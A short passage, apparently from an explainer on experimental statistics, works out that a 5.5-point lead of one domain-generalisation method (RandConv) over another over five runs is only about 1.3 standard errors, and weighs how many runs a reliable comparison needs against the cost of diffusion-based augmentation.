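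$$\sqrt{\frac{9.0^2}{5} + \frac{2.0^2}{5}} \approx 4.1$$

so a lead of 5.5 points is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. To bring the standard error of RandConv's average alone down to one point, they would have needed about 80 runs. That is affordable for a ResNet-18 on a few thousand images, but much less so for a method that has to generate new pictures with a diffusion model in every run.
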